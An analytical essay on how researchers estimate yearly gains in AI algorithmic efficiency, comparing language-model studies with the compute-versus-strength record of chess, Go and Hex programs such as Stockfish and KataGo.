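Researchers know that Δ is about 0.55 units a year and estimate *g* at roughly 4.1. But nobody observes *k* at the frontier, because it describes how much last year's method would have improved with this year's compute. If *k* were 0.39, larger runs alone would explain the whole rise. As *k* approaches zero, the implied efficiency gain grows without limit.

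Ho's team has a separate *k* for each of its three Llama families, and another for all the models with known training compute. The table shows the result of putting each value into the formula above, alongside the team's rate for frontier models, which comes from a fuller analysis.

| Source of *k* | *k* | Yearly gain from the formula | Ho and colleagues' own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 24x | 20x |
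| Llama | 0.18 | 5.2x | 5x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 3.8x | 4x |
| All models | 0.22 | 3.0x | 2.7x |

The frontier record is the same in every row, so all the variation comes from *k*. Ho's team is suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value, which implies far faster progress than earlier studies found, but had no strong reason to exclude it. The value for all models is probably too high, because developers adopted better methods while enlarging their training runs, and a line fitted through all the models counts some of the methods' benefit as a benefit of compute.

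Researchers could find out how much compute an old method needs to reach a new performance level by training it at that scale, but if they do so only now, they learn about a level that other models have already passed. Aaron Scher points out that if anyone had scaled up the models of 2012, as Hernandez and Brown imagined, researchers looking back would now be measuring catch-up progress. The giant old model would have reached its performance level first, and newer methods would have matched it later with less compute.

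### Lines through the cheapest models

The simplest way to estimate the yearly rate of efficiency gains, which Epoch AI calls "lines on a graph", needs no formula for capability. A researcher picks a score, lists the models that reached it in order of release, and keeps each one that used less training compute than every model before it. The researcher then plots these models' compute on a logarithmic scale against release date and fits a line, whose slope gives the rate.

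Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain for image classifiers has this form and is equivalent to about 1.7-fold a year. They counted the operations themselves, whereas researchers who study commercial models usually have to rely on outside estimates of training compute.

Scher applied the method to models from 2023 to 2025, using training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten widely used tests. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, scored higher and took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an 11-fold saving. But the newer model reasons in writing before it answers, and it produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Running the newer model therefore uses some of the compute saved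 in training.

Scher repeated the exercise at every fifth point on the index. The table gives eight of his thirteen levels.

| Index score | Models that reached it | Record-setters | Time from first record to last | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51 | 8 | 28 months | 8.6x |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | 12 months | 210x |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | 8 months | 16.5x |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 7 months | 30,000x |
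| 50 | 10 | 2 | 5 weeks | 2.1x |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | 7 weeks | 11x |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | 8 weeks | 5.7x |
| 65 | 2 | 1 | – | no estimate |

Fewer models have reached the higher scores, and they cover a shorter period. At 65 points one model holds the only record, so no trend can be estimated. At 50 points the estimate depends on two models released 36 days apart, and the later one used about 7% less compute. Over a year that pace compounds to a 2.1-fold gain in efficiency. If the later model had used 20% less, the same method would have given a nearly tenfold gain, and outside estimates of training compute are hardly precise enough to tell 7% from 20%.

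The measured rate depends just as much on which model reaches a level first. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less compute. At 50 points, Scher's rate is 2.1-fold a year only because he left out models whose compute is uncertain. When he included them, Grok 4 became the first to reach 50, and the rate rose to about 10¹⁶-fold a year.

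Scher calculated a median rate of 16-fold a year across the levels, and a weighted average, taken on a logarithmic scale, of 57-fold. The weighted average gives no weight to levels of 50 points or above. Neither figure is very informative about the newest levels, and the weighted average depends heavily on the 45-point level, without which it falls to about 25-fold.

One reader suspected that two models known for using a lot of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the results. Scher removed both, and the median stayed at 16-fold while the weighted average fell only to 44-fold. The reader accepted this but still doubted a method whose results vary so much with choices that shouldn't matter. Scher replied that he wasn't confident in the exact number either, but was confident that catch-up progress was much faster than the threefold rate he had previously believed. Epoch AI lists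 his overall guess as 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Ho's team also drew lines of this kind on its own capability scale. The rates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The team trusted them less than its main estimate because there were few models at each level. Scher thinks the rates deserve more trust than the main estimate, which takes its value of *k* from only twelve Llama models. Both objections are fair, because the lines need many models at the same level, the formula needs many models with the same recipe, and companies release few of either.

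### Formulas fitted to many models

A statistical model can be fitted to all the data, including AI models that never reached the same score. Ho and colleagues fitted a year-based formula in 2024 and estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a nearly threefold reduction a year, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. When they pooled the ten versions of the formula that best predicted held-out data, the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. Epoch AI now estimates a 3-fold reduction a year, with an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold based on updated data.

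Their 22,000-fold total is this rate compounded from 2014 to 2023. They didn't observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data, which is unsurprising, since an early researcher would have had to train an old design with an enormous budget. The total therefore depends on the formula's estimates for comparisons that nobody made.

Ho and colleagues' treatment of Transformers illustrates how much the method of filling in unmeasured performance can matter. They assumed that Transformers multiply the loss by a constant and that every design has the same exponents. They estimated that a Transformer was worth about 6.6 times more compute at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 times more at 10²⁵. Gundlach's team, which let the slopes differ between designs, estimated a 352-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Some of the difference comes from the data, but a formula with shared exponents can hardly produce a gain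 that grows a lot with scale.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used families of models with a common recipe, much as Ho's team did to find *k*. They measured capability by the time horizon, developed by the research organisation METR. A system's time horizon is how long people need for the software tasks that it completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes, with similar slopes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. From this they estimated that efficiency improved about 3.5-fold a year.

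### When the best methods and the biggest budgets go together

All these fits treat a company's training budget as unrelated to the quality of its methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can badly distort the result. He criticizes the 2024 formula, which implies that every company has equally good methods in any given year.

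In the formula, the yearly rate of progress in using data is β_year/β, where β_year is the yearly effect of better methods on loss and β is the effect of more data. If companies with the best methods also train on the most data, perhaps because skilled data engineers help with both, the fitted β will include part of the methods' benefit. This makes β too large and the estimated rate of progress too low.

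The bias could also be in the opposite direction. If a company's better methods let it release the leading model with modest amounts of data, it has less reason to collect more. Better methods would then tend to accompany smaller datasets, so the estimate of β would be too low and the estimated rate too high. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes in Ho's data and a true rate of 45% a year. With a correlation of 0.5 between data and the hidden quality of methods, the estimated rate was 16.5% a year. With a correlation of −0.5, it was 93%. These numbers depend on how much he assumed companies' methods differ.

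Whitfill compared estimates of β for evidence on the direction of the error. Controlled experiments, in which every model uses the same method, gave about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Taken at face value, the fit overstates progress about ninefold, but Whitfill calls this a first pass and notes that the results could differ for many other reasons.

One such reason is the loss floor, which the formula behind the experiments includes but Ho's preferred version leaves out. Without a floor, the exponent describes how fast the whole loss falls instead of only the part above the floor. If that part is a tenth of the total, an exponent of 0.37 will look like 0.037. The yearly term will shrink by the same factor, so their ratio, and therefore the rate of progress, will hardly change. Ho and colleagues found that adding a floor made no practical difference to their result. The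 gap in β is therefore weak evidence for a ninefold error, but bias in either direction is a real possibility. Anson Ho calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

### The yearly rates side by side

*Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 summary of their study of image classifiers, estimates that efficiency doubled every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. Epoch AI calculated from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper that their extrapolated experiments imply a gain of about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP. The table converts all the estimates to yearly rates.

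| Estimate | Basis | Yearly gain | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers at AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7x | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Formula fitted to image classifiers | 2.5x | 1.4x to 8x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.2x | not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Formula fitted to language-model loss | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
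| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon within model families | 3.5x | 2x to 40x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability scale, main estimate | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Lines through the cheapest models | 10x | 2x to 400x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Regression on compute and date | 20x | 7x to 40x |
| Scher | Lines through the cheapest models | 16x (median), 57x (weighted) | 2x to 30,000x |

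The rates also differ in what they include. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, while Scher's and the 2025 estimates include some of the benefit of post-training. This difference probably explains part of the rise in rates down the table, but too few figures on post-training compute are public to say how much.

Anson Ho's best guess, which counts all training, is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He doubts that so many methods would point to rapid progress by coincidence. The methods do agree, but they aren't independent. Scher's compute estimates and those of the 2025 study both come from Epoch AI, so an error in the figure for one influential model would affect both.

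### A forecast with a deadline

Catch-up rates at least yield predictions that can be checked. In December 2025 Scher made one based on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index and took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. He predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least compute used to train any model scoring 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20 times less.

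The reader who had criticised his method made a forecast too.

| Forecaster | Compute needed to score 65 | 80% interval | Implied saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20x |
| The reader | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13x |

The two had argued at length about the method, but their forecasts were close. The reader expected the measured saving to overstate real progress, because developers increasingly train models to do well on popular tests and newer models use more compute when they answer.

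The reader also assumed, wrongly, that the index would behave predictably for a year. Artificial Analysis moved to a new version on 7 September 2026. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) put the two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at 53. By the deadline, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. No model had scored 65 on that scale with any amount of compute, so both forecasts, read literally, failed.

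But that failure isn't evidence about efficiency, because a score of 65 marks a much higher level on the new index than on the old one. The best models of late 2026 are not weaker than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The forecast is unresolved on the question that Scher and the reader meant to ask. To settle it, someone could run the 2025 tests on small models released before the deadline. It would be easier to retest DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the current index and use its new score as the threshold. Either way, they would need reliable compute figures for the small models, which companies often don't publish.

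Even a clear success would have confirmed only a rate of catch-up, not of progress at the frontier.

### What extrapolation and reruns can prove

If nobody has trained an old method at a larger budget, a researcher can extrapolate its curve from the budgets at which it has been trained. A family of models trained with one recipe on different amounts of compute provides such a curve. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, which span roughly four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope for all families and tests explained about 91% of the variation left after accounting for their different starting levels. This is decent evidence that the old and new recipes have similar slopes within that range.

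The largest models, however, fell below the line, and these matter most for the frontier. If older training methods do level off, extra compute alone would have improved performance less than a straight line predicts, and better methods would account for more of the recent records. But the Llama 3.1 models all trained on the same text whatever their size, so the larger ones had less data than they could have used well. When Whitfill's team adjusted for this with a standard scaling law, the shared slope explained about 95% of the variation. Some curvature may remain, and the team doesn't consider its evidence from two model families decisive.

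Extrapolation can rule out parallel curves if the slopes clearly differ within the tested range, but, as with the LSTM, it can't establish that parallel curves stay parallel beyond that range.

Rerunning an old recipe at a larger scale replaces part of the extrapolation with a measurement, and may be most useful as a test of extrapolation. Researchers could train a 2020 recipe and a modern one at budgets up to 10²² FLOP, publish a prediction of the gap between them at 10²⁴, and then train both at that budget. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the two large runs would take about 700,000 H100-hours, a third of what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b. A correct prediction would be one case in which researchers predicted a gain from runs with a hundredth of the compute. It would not cover today's largest runs, which use about 500 times more compute than the 10²⁴ runs.

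Measuring the gain at the frontier would take far more compute than measuring it at lower performance levels. Suppose the newest method is six times as efficient as the old one, and the best model in the world was trained with it using 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Matching that model with the old method would take 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times as much compute for a model that is no better.

Comparing the two methods at the same budget would take only one extra record-sized run, but no company has an obvious commercial reason to pay for it. Ho and colleagues approximated this comparison using models that had already been released. They grouped models by training compute, allowing a factor of about 1.4 either way, and measured how fast the best capability rose within each group. The median rate across groups was about 0.4 units a year. The rate was 0.2 units a year among nine models trained with around 3 × 10²⁵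 FLOP, and 1.2 among models trained with around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the largest budgets in use. With the team's average *k* of 0.168, these two rates are equivalent to yearly efficiency gains of threefold and more than a thousandfold. The higher figure comes from only three models, so one early run that used its compute badly could account for most of it.

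## What chess and Go programs show

Nobody has rerun an old language-model recipe at today's largest training budgets, but the equivalent test in chess costs almost nothing. Old chess programs still run on new computers, and researchers can imitate an old computer by limiting how many positions a modern program examines. They can therefore measure how much stronger new software is on the same hardware and how much more hardware old software needs to catch up.

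Most chess results concern the compute an engine uses while it plays, not training compute. An engine searches possible continuations, and its strength depends on how many it examines and how well it judges the resulting positions. Modern Go programs and research programs for Hex, a simpler game, first train a neural network by playing against themselves, so they also provide evidence about training compute.

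### Elo ratings

The Elo scale turns match results into ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}.$$

A rating gap of 100 points gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 64%, and a gap of 400 points gives 91%, or ten wins for every loss when there are no draws. Only differences between ratings matter, since adding the same number to every rating changes no prediction.

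A score of 64% in 100 games can mean 64 wins and 36 losses, or 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. A chess game without a serious mistake usually ends in a draw. When two engines rarely make losing mistakes, the stronger one can't score much more than 50%, even if it searches further ahead. The same improvement then adds fewer Elo points.

### Separating software from hardware

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, with perhaps half of that coming from hardware, though she calls the estimates of hardware's share very noisy.

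Grace's evidence for the effect of hardware includes a 1970s experiment in which Ken Thompson had versions of his program Belle play each other at different search depths. Between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, searching one level deeper added about 200 points. Above 2,000 it added less. Each extra level required a computer roughly six times as fast, so 200 points per level is about 77 points per doubling of compute. For software, she compared two versions of the engine Rybka on equivalent hardware. The 2006 version was about 200 points weaker than the later one.

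Thompson, Ge and Manso's *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) seems to give software a much smaller role. They fitted a line through 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or 73 per doubling. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength, leaving 12% for everything else, including better algorithms.

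That 12% doesn't measure how much software contributed. The programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year, while their computing power grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 of a tenfold increase. That works out to about 270 points per tenfold increase, close to the fitted 242. The fit would give much the same slope whether the yearly gain came mostly from hardware or mostly from software, because both improved steadily over the same decades. Whitfill's criticism of the estimates for language models applies here too.

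Thompson and colleagues defend their causal reading by citing engineers' experiments in which more compute improved results. Those experiments show that compute helps, but they don't rule out a large contribution from software. Their slope may still be roughly right for hardware alone. Before IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its designers expected about 200 rating points from each tenfold increase in speed.

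### A modern engine on old hardware

A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for some ability but nobody has written the software for it. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 forum post, reports a direct test in which Stockfish 8, a strong open-source chess engine, could search only as much as older computers could have managed. With the compute of a 1994 desktop PC, it reached Kasparov's level of 2,850 points. Three years later, Deep Blue still needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips.

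The post puts the gain from better algorithms at two to three orders of magnitude of compute. The gap narrowed on even slower machines, where no program can search much. Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network, lost more strength than Stockfish on slow computers and needed about twice the compute to reach 3,000 points. In both cases, newer software gained more from faster hardware, as the scale-dependent view predicts.

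A follow-up from July 2021, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, matched the engine to old computers more carefully. It found that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 PC, whereas the PC engines actually in use reached it only around 2006. In the test, Stockfish 8 played copies of itself that had half as much time, and the author halved the time repeatedly. The table groups the twelve halvings into four bands of three, because results for single halvings vary a lot by chance.

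| Positions searched per move | Rating at each end | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 34,000 | 1,903 to 2,716 | 271 |
| 34,000 to 273,000 | 2,716 to 3,030 | 105 |
| 273,000 to 2.2 million | 3,030 to 3,240 | 70 |
| 2.2 million to 17.5 million | 3,240 to 3,302 | 21 |

The last doubling added only 14 points, which corresponds to a score of 52%, or four wins and 96 draws in 100 games. Each step at this end of the scale is based on about 100 games, so the error on any one step is about as large as the gain. But the last four doublings added 35, 28, 20 and 14 points, a steady decline that is hard to attribute to chance. The point at which returns fall also varies by engine. Stockfish 8 dropped below 70 points per doubling at around 1 million positions per move, and the older Houdini 3 did so at about 4 million.

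When the curve is this flat, any estimate of how much extra compute would match a gain in strength is very uncertain. Stockfish 11 was about 150 points stronger than Stockfish 8 at the same speed. If Stockfish 8 kept gaining 14 points per doubling of compute, it would need almost eleven doublings to catch up, or about 1,700 times as much compute. At 28 points per doubling, it would need only about 40 times as much. If returns kept falling, it might never catch up.

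The author did not run Stockfish 14 at different speeds, but expected its curve to be virtually the same as Stockfish 8's, only shifted to the right and upward. The upward shift would matter most at the frontier, because the newer engine's curve would flatten out at a higher level.

### One software change, measured both ways

*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes matches between old and new engines to answer the question in its title, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had asked. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports a 2021 attempt in which Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish. The result shows that the gap between the engines is large, but not how large.

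A comparison of Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, worked better. It gave two measurements of the same eight years of software development:

- **Compute saved:** Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, with an uncertainty of 30 to 35.
- **Strength gained:** on equal hardware, Stockfish 13 was 379 points stronger according to CCRL, a rating list that includes many different engines.

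In the Stockfish team's own matches between versions, the gap was 631 points. According to the post, this figure is inflated, because an engine that plays mainly against its own earlier versions tends to gain more points than it would against other engines.

The measurements roughly agree. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points with eight times more compute, or 63 per doubling. At that rate, 32 times more compute, which is five doublings, would add 315 points. That is fairly close to 379, given that the list uses different opponents and time limits.

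A good desktop processor also became about eight times faster between 2013 and 2021. Since 189 is half of 379 and 30% of 631, the post concludes that compute explains 30–50% of progress and software the rest. This understates software's share. The 379 points are the gap on equal hardware, so they all come from software, and faster processors added another 189. Software therefore supplied about two-thirds of the 568-point total. Counting doublings gives a similar answer, with five from software and three from hardware.

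A saving of this size can add different amounts of strength to the best engine, as the results for Stockfish 8 show. The table assumes that a new method helps Stockfish 8 as much as 32 times more compute would, at every search size.

| Positions per move without the new method | Positions per move it is equivalent to | Rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 137,000 | 1,903 to 2,977 | 1,074 |
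| 68,000 | 2.2 million | 2,802 to 3,240 | 438 |
| 546,000 | 17.5 million | 3,097 to 3,302 | 205 |

A 32-fold compute saving adds five times as many points at the bottom of the table as at the top of the engine's range. Beyond 17.5 million positions, 32 times as many would add at most about 70 points if no further doubling adds more than the last one did. The saving is equivalent to extra compute by construction here, but it hardly improves the strongest engine.

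The comparison of Stockfish 3 and 13 used games with at most 30 seconds per side. The author strongly assumed that longer games would give the same result but did not test them. If Stockfish 3's strength levels off with longer thinking times, as Stockfish 8's does, it would need more than 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13 in long games.

### A neural network inside Stockfish

Until August 2020, Stockfish judged positions with a formula based on chess concepts, which experts wrote by hand and tuned with many test games. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the replacement, a small neural network that learned from evaluations of millions of positions. Developers had first used this kind of network in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The network runs fast on ordinary processors, but Stockfish could search only about half as many positions per second with it.

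The engine became stronger despite this. The Chessprogramming Wiki puts the gain at 80 Elo points or more in Stockfish's test matches, and Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports a claim of 100. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports that Stockfish 12, the first full release with the network, was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11. Stockfish 12 typically won at least ten pairs of games for each pair it lost.

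The network's advantage then grew to about 250 points by August 2023, when the developers deleted the hand-written formula, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. Improvements to the networks probably explain most of the increase.

Stockfish 8 gained roughly 30 points per doubling of compute when searching one to four million positions per move. At that rate, an 80-point advantage is equivalent to about six times the compute, and a 250-point advantage to about 320 times. Tripling the gain in strength therefore multiplies the equivalent gain in compute by about fifty. These conversions are rough because they use a rate from an older engine and assume that it doesn't fall further.

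Stockfish's developers reported in 2021 that version 14 was at least 400 Elo points stronger than version 7, a top engine of 2016. That is an average gain of 80 points a year. If the figure comes from matches between Stockfish versions, it probably overstates the gain against other engines. Even so, better software kept raising the strength of the best chess engines after extra search had begun to add little.

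Comparisons of engines on equal hardware leave out the compute that developers used to train the network. Christiano's question allows for this, since big computers produced some of the data that engines use, such as tables of solved endgames. A researcher who compares only the finished engines counts that compute as a software gain. The same happens when a researcher leaves out the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher.

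### Go before and after neural networks

Go has far more possible moves than chess. After each player has moved once, a chess game can be in 400 positions and a Go game in about 130,000. In 1997 an astrophysicist told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go.

Before neural networks, the main advance in Go programs was Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006. A program plays many simulated games from the current position and looks more closely at the moves that win more often. The method doesn't need a formula for judging positions, which nobody had managed to write well for Go. A program using it reached advanced amateur level on a small 9×9 board.

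Programs that used simulated games gained about 100 Elo points from each doubling of compute, and the gain shrank as they grew stronger. In a 2008 study that Grace cites, the organisers gave MoGo, one of the best programs at the time, 64 simulated games per move and the weaker FatMan 1,024 to make them about equal. FatMan therefore needed up to 16 times as many simulated games to match MoGo, though a simulated game may not take the same compute in both. Grace also found that Go programs improved by about one handicap stone a year over three decades, again with roughly half of the gain from hardware.

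AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, combined search with neural networks. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 a year later. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. Its wins therefore came from both better methods and far more compute, and the match results don't show how much each contributed.

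In the Go analysis, ten times more compute went with 246 more Elo points, almost the same as in chess. But compute explained only 49% of the variation in strength. Go programs were typically about 400 points above or below the fitted line, equivalent to a 40-fold difference in compute. In chess the typical distance was 180 points, equivalent to a five- to sixfold difference. Better methods may have mattered more in Go, but the Go data are also less precise, because the researchers had to infer ratings from games in which programs received handicap stones.

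DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games, and AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and shogi. The neural network suggests promising moves and predicts who will win. A tree search uses these suggestions to find better moves, which the program plays in games against itself. Training then adjusts the network to match the moves the search chose and the results of the games. AlphaZero's main Go run used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips for several days, equivalent to running a single chip for about 41 years.

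### Fifty times less training compute

Facebook's replication of this method, ELF OpenGo, used about 74 GPU-years on V100s. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes KataGo, which beat ELF's final model after 1.4 GPU-years of training, about 50 times less. KataGo won 60–64% of the games in three 400-game matches under different conditions, a lead of 69 to 96 Elo points.

Much of the saving came from getting more information out of each game. AlphaZero learns to predict winners from a single result per game, so it would benefit from playing many quick games. But it learns to suggest moves by imitating a deep search, which is slow. KataGo does a deep search on a randomly chosen quarter of its turns and a fast one on the rest. It also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point on the board. When it loses a game because it misjudged one area,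 the record of who owned each point shows which area it was.

Wu measured the effect of each technique by leaving it out of a two-day training run. The table shows each result both as the strength lost at equal compute and as the extra training time needed to reach equal strength.

| Technique left out | Elo points lost | Training time needed to reach the lower rating, relative to full KataGo |
|---|---|---|
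| Mixing deep and fast searches | 87 | 1.37x |
| Forcing trial moves, then discarding the bad ones from training | 53 | 1.25x |
| Combining information from the whole board | 176 | 1.60x |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30x |
| Predicting score and ownership | 190 | 1.65x |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 161 | 1.55x |

At this stage of training, doubling compute added between 165 and 263 points, so even a 1.25-fold saving makes a clear difference in matches. In Stockfish's flat range, the same saving would add about 5 to 7 points.

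The six factors multiply to about 9.1, far less than 50. Wu thinks that differences in infrastructure and implementation explain part of the gap, and that his runs were too short to show the techniques' full value. Three of the techniques (forced trial moves, whole-board information and predicting the reply) had little effect early in training and more later, so their gains grew with the training budget, at least over two days.

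### What KataGo did with the savings

KataGo improved beyond ELF's level. The main run in Wu's paper took 513 GPU-days, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of the networks available by then at more than 15,000 GPU-days. The developers used better methods and about 30 times as much compute.

The KataGo project's records help separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power. A run that began in December 2019 took 12 to 14 days to pass the final strength of an earlier 19-day run. The project estimates that the new methods made learning 1.5 to 2 times more efficient. The run then continued for months on more GPUs.

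| Stage of the later run | Approximate GPU-days | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| End of the earlier run, for comparison | 513 | 908 |
| Day 15.5 | 450 | 959 |
| Day 117 | 4,900 | 1,687 |
| Day 157, after lowering the learning rate twice | 6,700 | 1,919 |

The GPU-days are calculated from the number of GPUs the project lists for each period. Between day 15.5 and day 117, compute grew about elevenfold and the rating rose 728 points, or about 210 points per doubling of compute. At that rate, learning 1.5 to 2 times more efficiently would add 120 to 210 points. The later run was 779 points ahead of the earlier one at day 117, so most of its lead came from training longer on more chips.

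This estimate relies on the new methods' own curve because nobody continued the earlier run to 4,900 GPU-days. The project also rated networks at equal numbers of searched positions, which favours the larger networks of the later stages because they use more compute on each position. The final jump, from 1,687 to 1,919, came mostly from lowering the learning rate, a change to the training schedule that used little compute.

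Volunteers have continued to train KataGo since November 2020 and have contributed more than 106 million training games. The KataGo training site records several improvements in method since then. A network released in January 2023 was about as strong as earlier networks with 60 blocks of layers but ran faster. One from May 2024 ran more slowly than its predecessors but was expected to be stronger given the same amount of time. In August 2026 the run switched to Transformers. The developers describe these as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier networks, and expect further gains from fixing problems in training them.

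The developers estimate that doubling speed during play adds roughly 150 to 250 points. Go programs are far stronger than any human, yet extra compute still improves them much more than it improves Stockfish, so a compute saving still makes the strongest Go program noticeably better.

### Hex and the limit of perfect play

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied training compute in Hex, a game small enough to solve. Two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect their sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and compared them with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly at these sizes. He set perfect play at zero Elo, so each rating shows how far a model is from perfect play.

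At every board size, strength stayed flat at first, then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and levelled off at perfect play. Doubling the compute adds about 150 points, which corresponds to a score of 70% under the Elo formula. Jones describes this as winning about two-thirds of the games, and notes that the same would happen if each player drew one random number for each unit of compute and the highest number won.

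Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones well, and the predictions improved as Jones added more boards to the fit. This supports using small experiments to forecast larger ones when the method stays the same, but Jones did not compare different methods.

Suppose a developer has just enough compute for perfect play on a 9×9 board and finds a method that needs half as much. The model already plays perfectly, so the new method can't make it any stronger. On a 10×10 board, the same budget would leave the old method about 430 points short of perfect play, and the new method would recover about 150 of those points. The 10×10 figures extrapolate Jones's fit by one board size.

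Jones also measured how far training compute can replace search during play. With ten times more training compute, a model could reach the same strength with about 15 times less search, until it was searching only one position. For example, a model that searches 64 positions per move would need only about four after ten times more training. A saving in training compute can therefore produce a player that uses less compute per move instead of a stronger one.

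*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago, two other board games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains how these results relate to the power laws of language models. If playing strength is defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of winning, Elo is proportional to the logarithm of strength. A steady Elo gain per tenfold increase in compute therefore means that strength follows a power law in compute. Jones's 500 points correspond to strength growing as compute to the power of 1.25.

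The table compares the estimates across the three games.

| Game and source | What grew | Elo points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* | Search during play | 271 falling to 21 |
| Chess, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* | Search during play | 63 |
| Chess, Thompson and colleagues | Computing power, with software improving alongside | 73 |
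| Go before AlphaGo, Grace | Search during play | About 100, falling |
| Go, KataGo | Speed during play | 150 to 250 |
| Hex, Jones | Training compute | 150, then 0 at perfect play |

### How far the analogy holds

The relation between compute saved and strength gained depends only on the shape of the curves of strength against compute, so it applies to language models as well as games. The size of the gains may differ, because games are unusually easy to learn from and performance in them is unusually easy to measure.

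A game's rules never change, and every game ends with an exact result that is easy to check. Stockfish's developers can test a code change in thousands of games. Most of these last about 30 seconds, while the respected competitions allow from several minutes to an hour and a half. Like language-model developers, they choose methods in small tests and use them at larger scale. But they find out about a wrong choice from later matches within days. A language-model developer may have to wait for a large training run to find out, and even then the tests may not measure what users care about.

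Self-play also lets developers generate as much training data as their compute allows. KataGo's main run generated about 241 million training samples from 4.2 million of its own games. Halving the compute needed per game lets a developer play twice as many. Language-model developers who make a similar gain may not have more good text to train on. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, is closer to self-play, but the set of problems is limited and solving them is only part of the goal.

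Even in a game, where a single number measures success, that number leaves out a lot. Elo assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C by a predictable margin. Jones points out that this assumption fails completely in a game like rock-paper-scissors. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* shows that it can also fail for a superhuman program. Opponents trained specifically to exploit KataGo beat it, exposing a weakness that decades of rising ratings had not ruled out. Language models do many different tasks, so a single capability score may leave out much more.

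Methods may also fail to transfer from one game to another. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) drew on KataGo's techniques to train a chess program with limited compute. It warns that the usefulness of these techniques depends on the game, because the same compute may need to be used differently to complete more long Go games than to search more chess positions.

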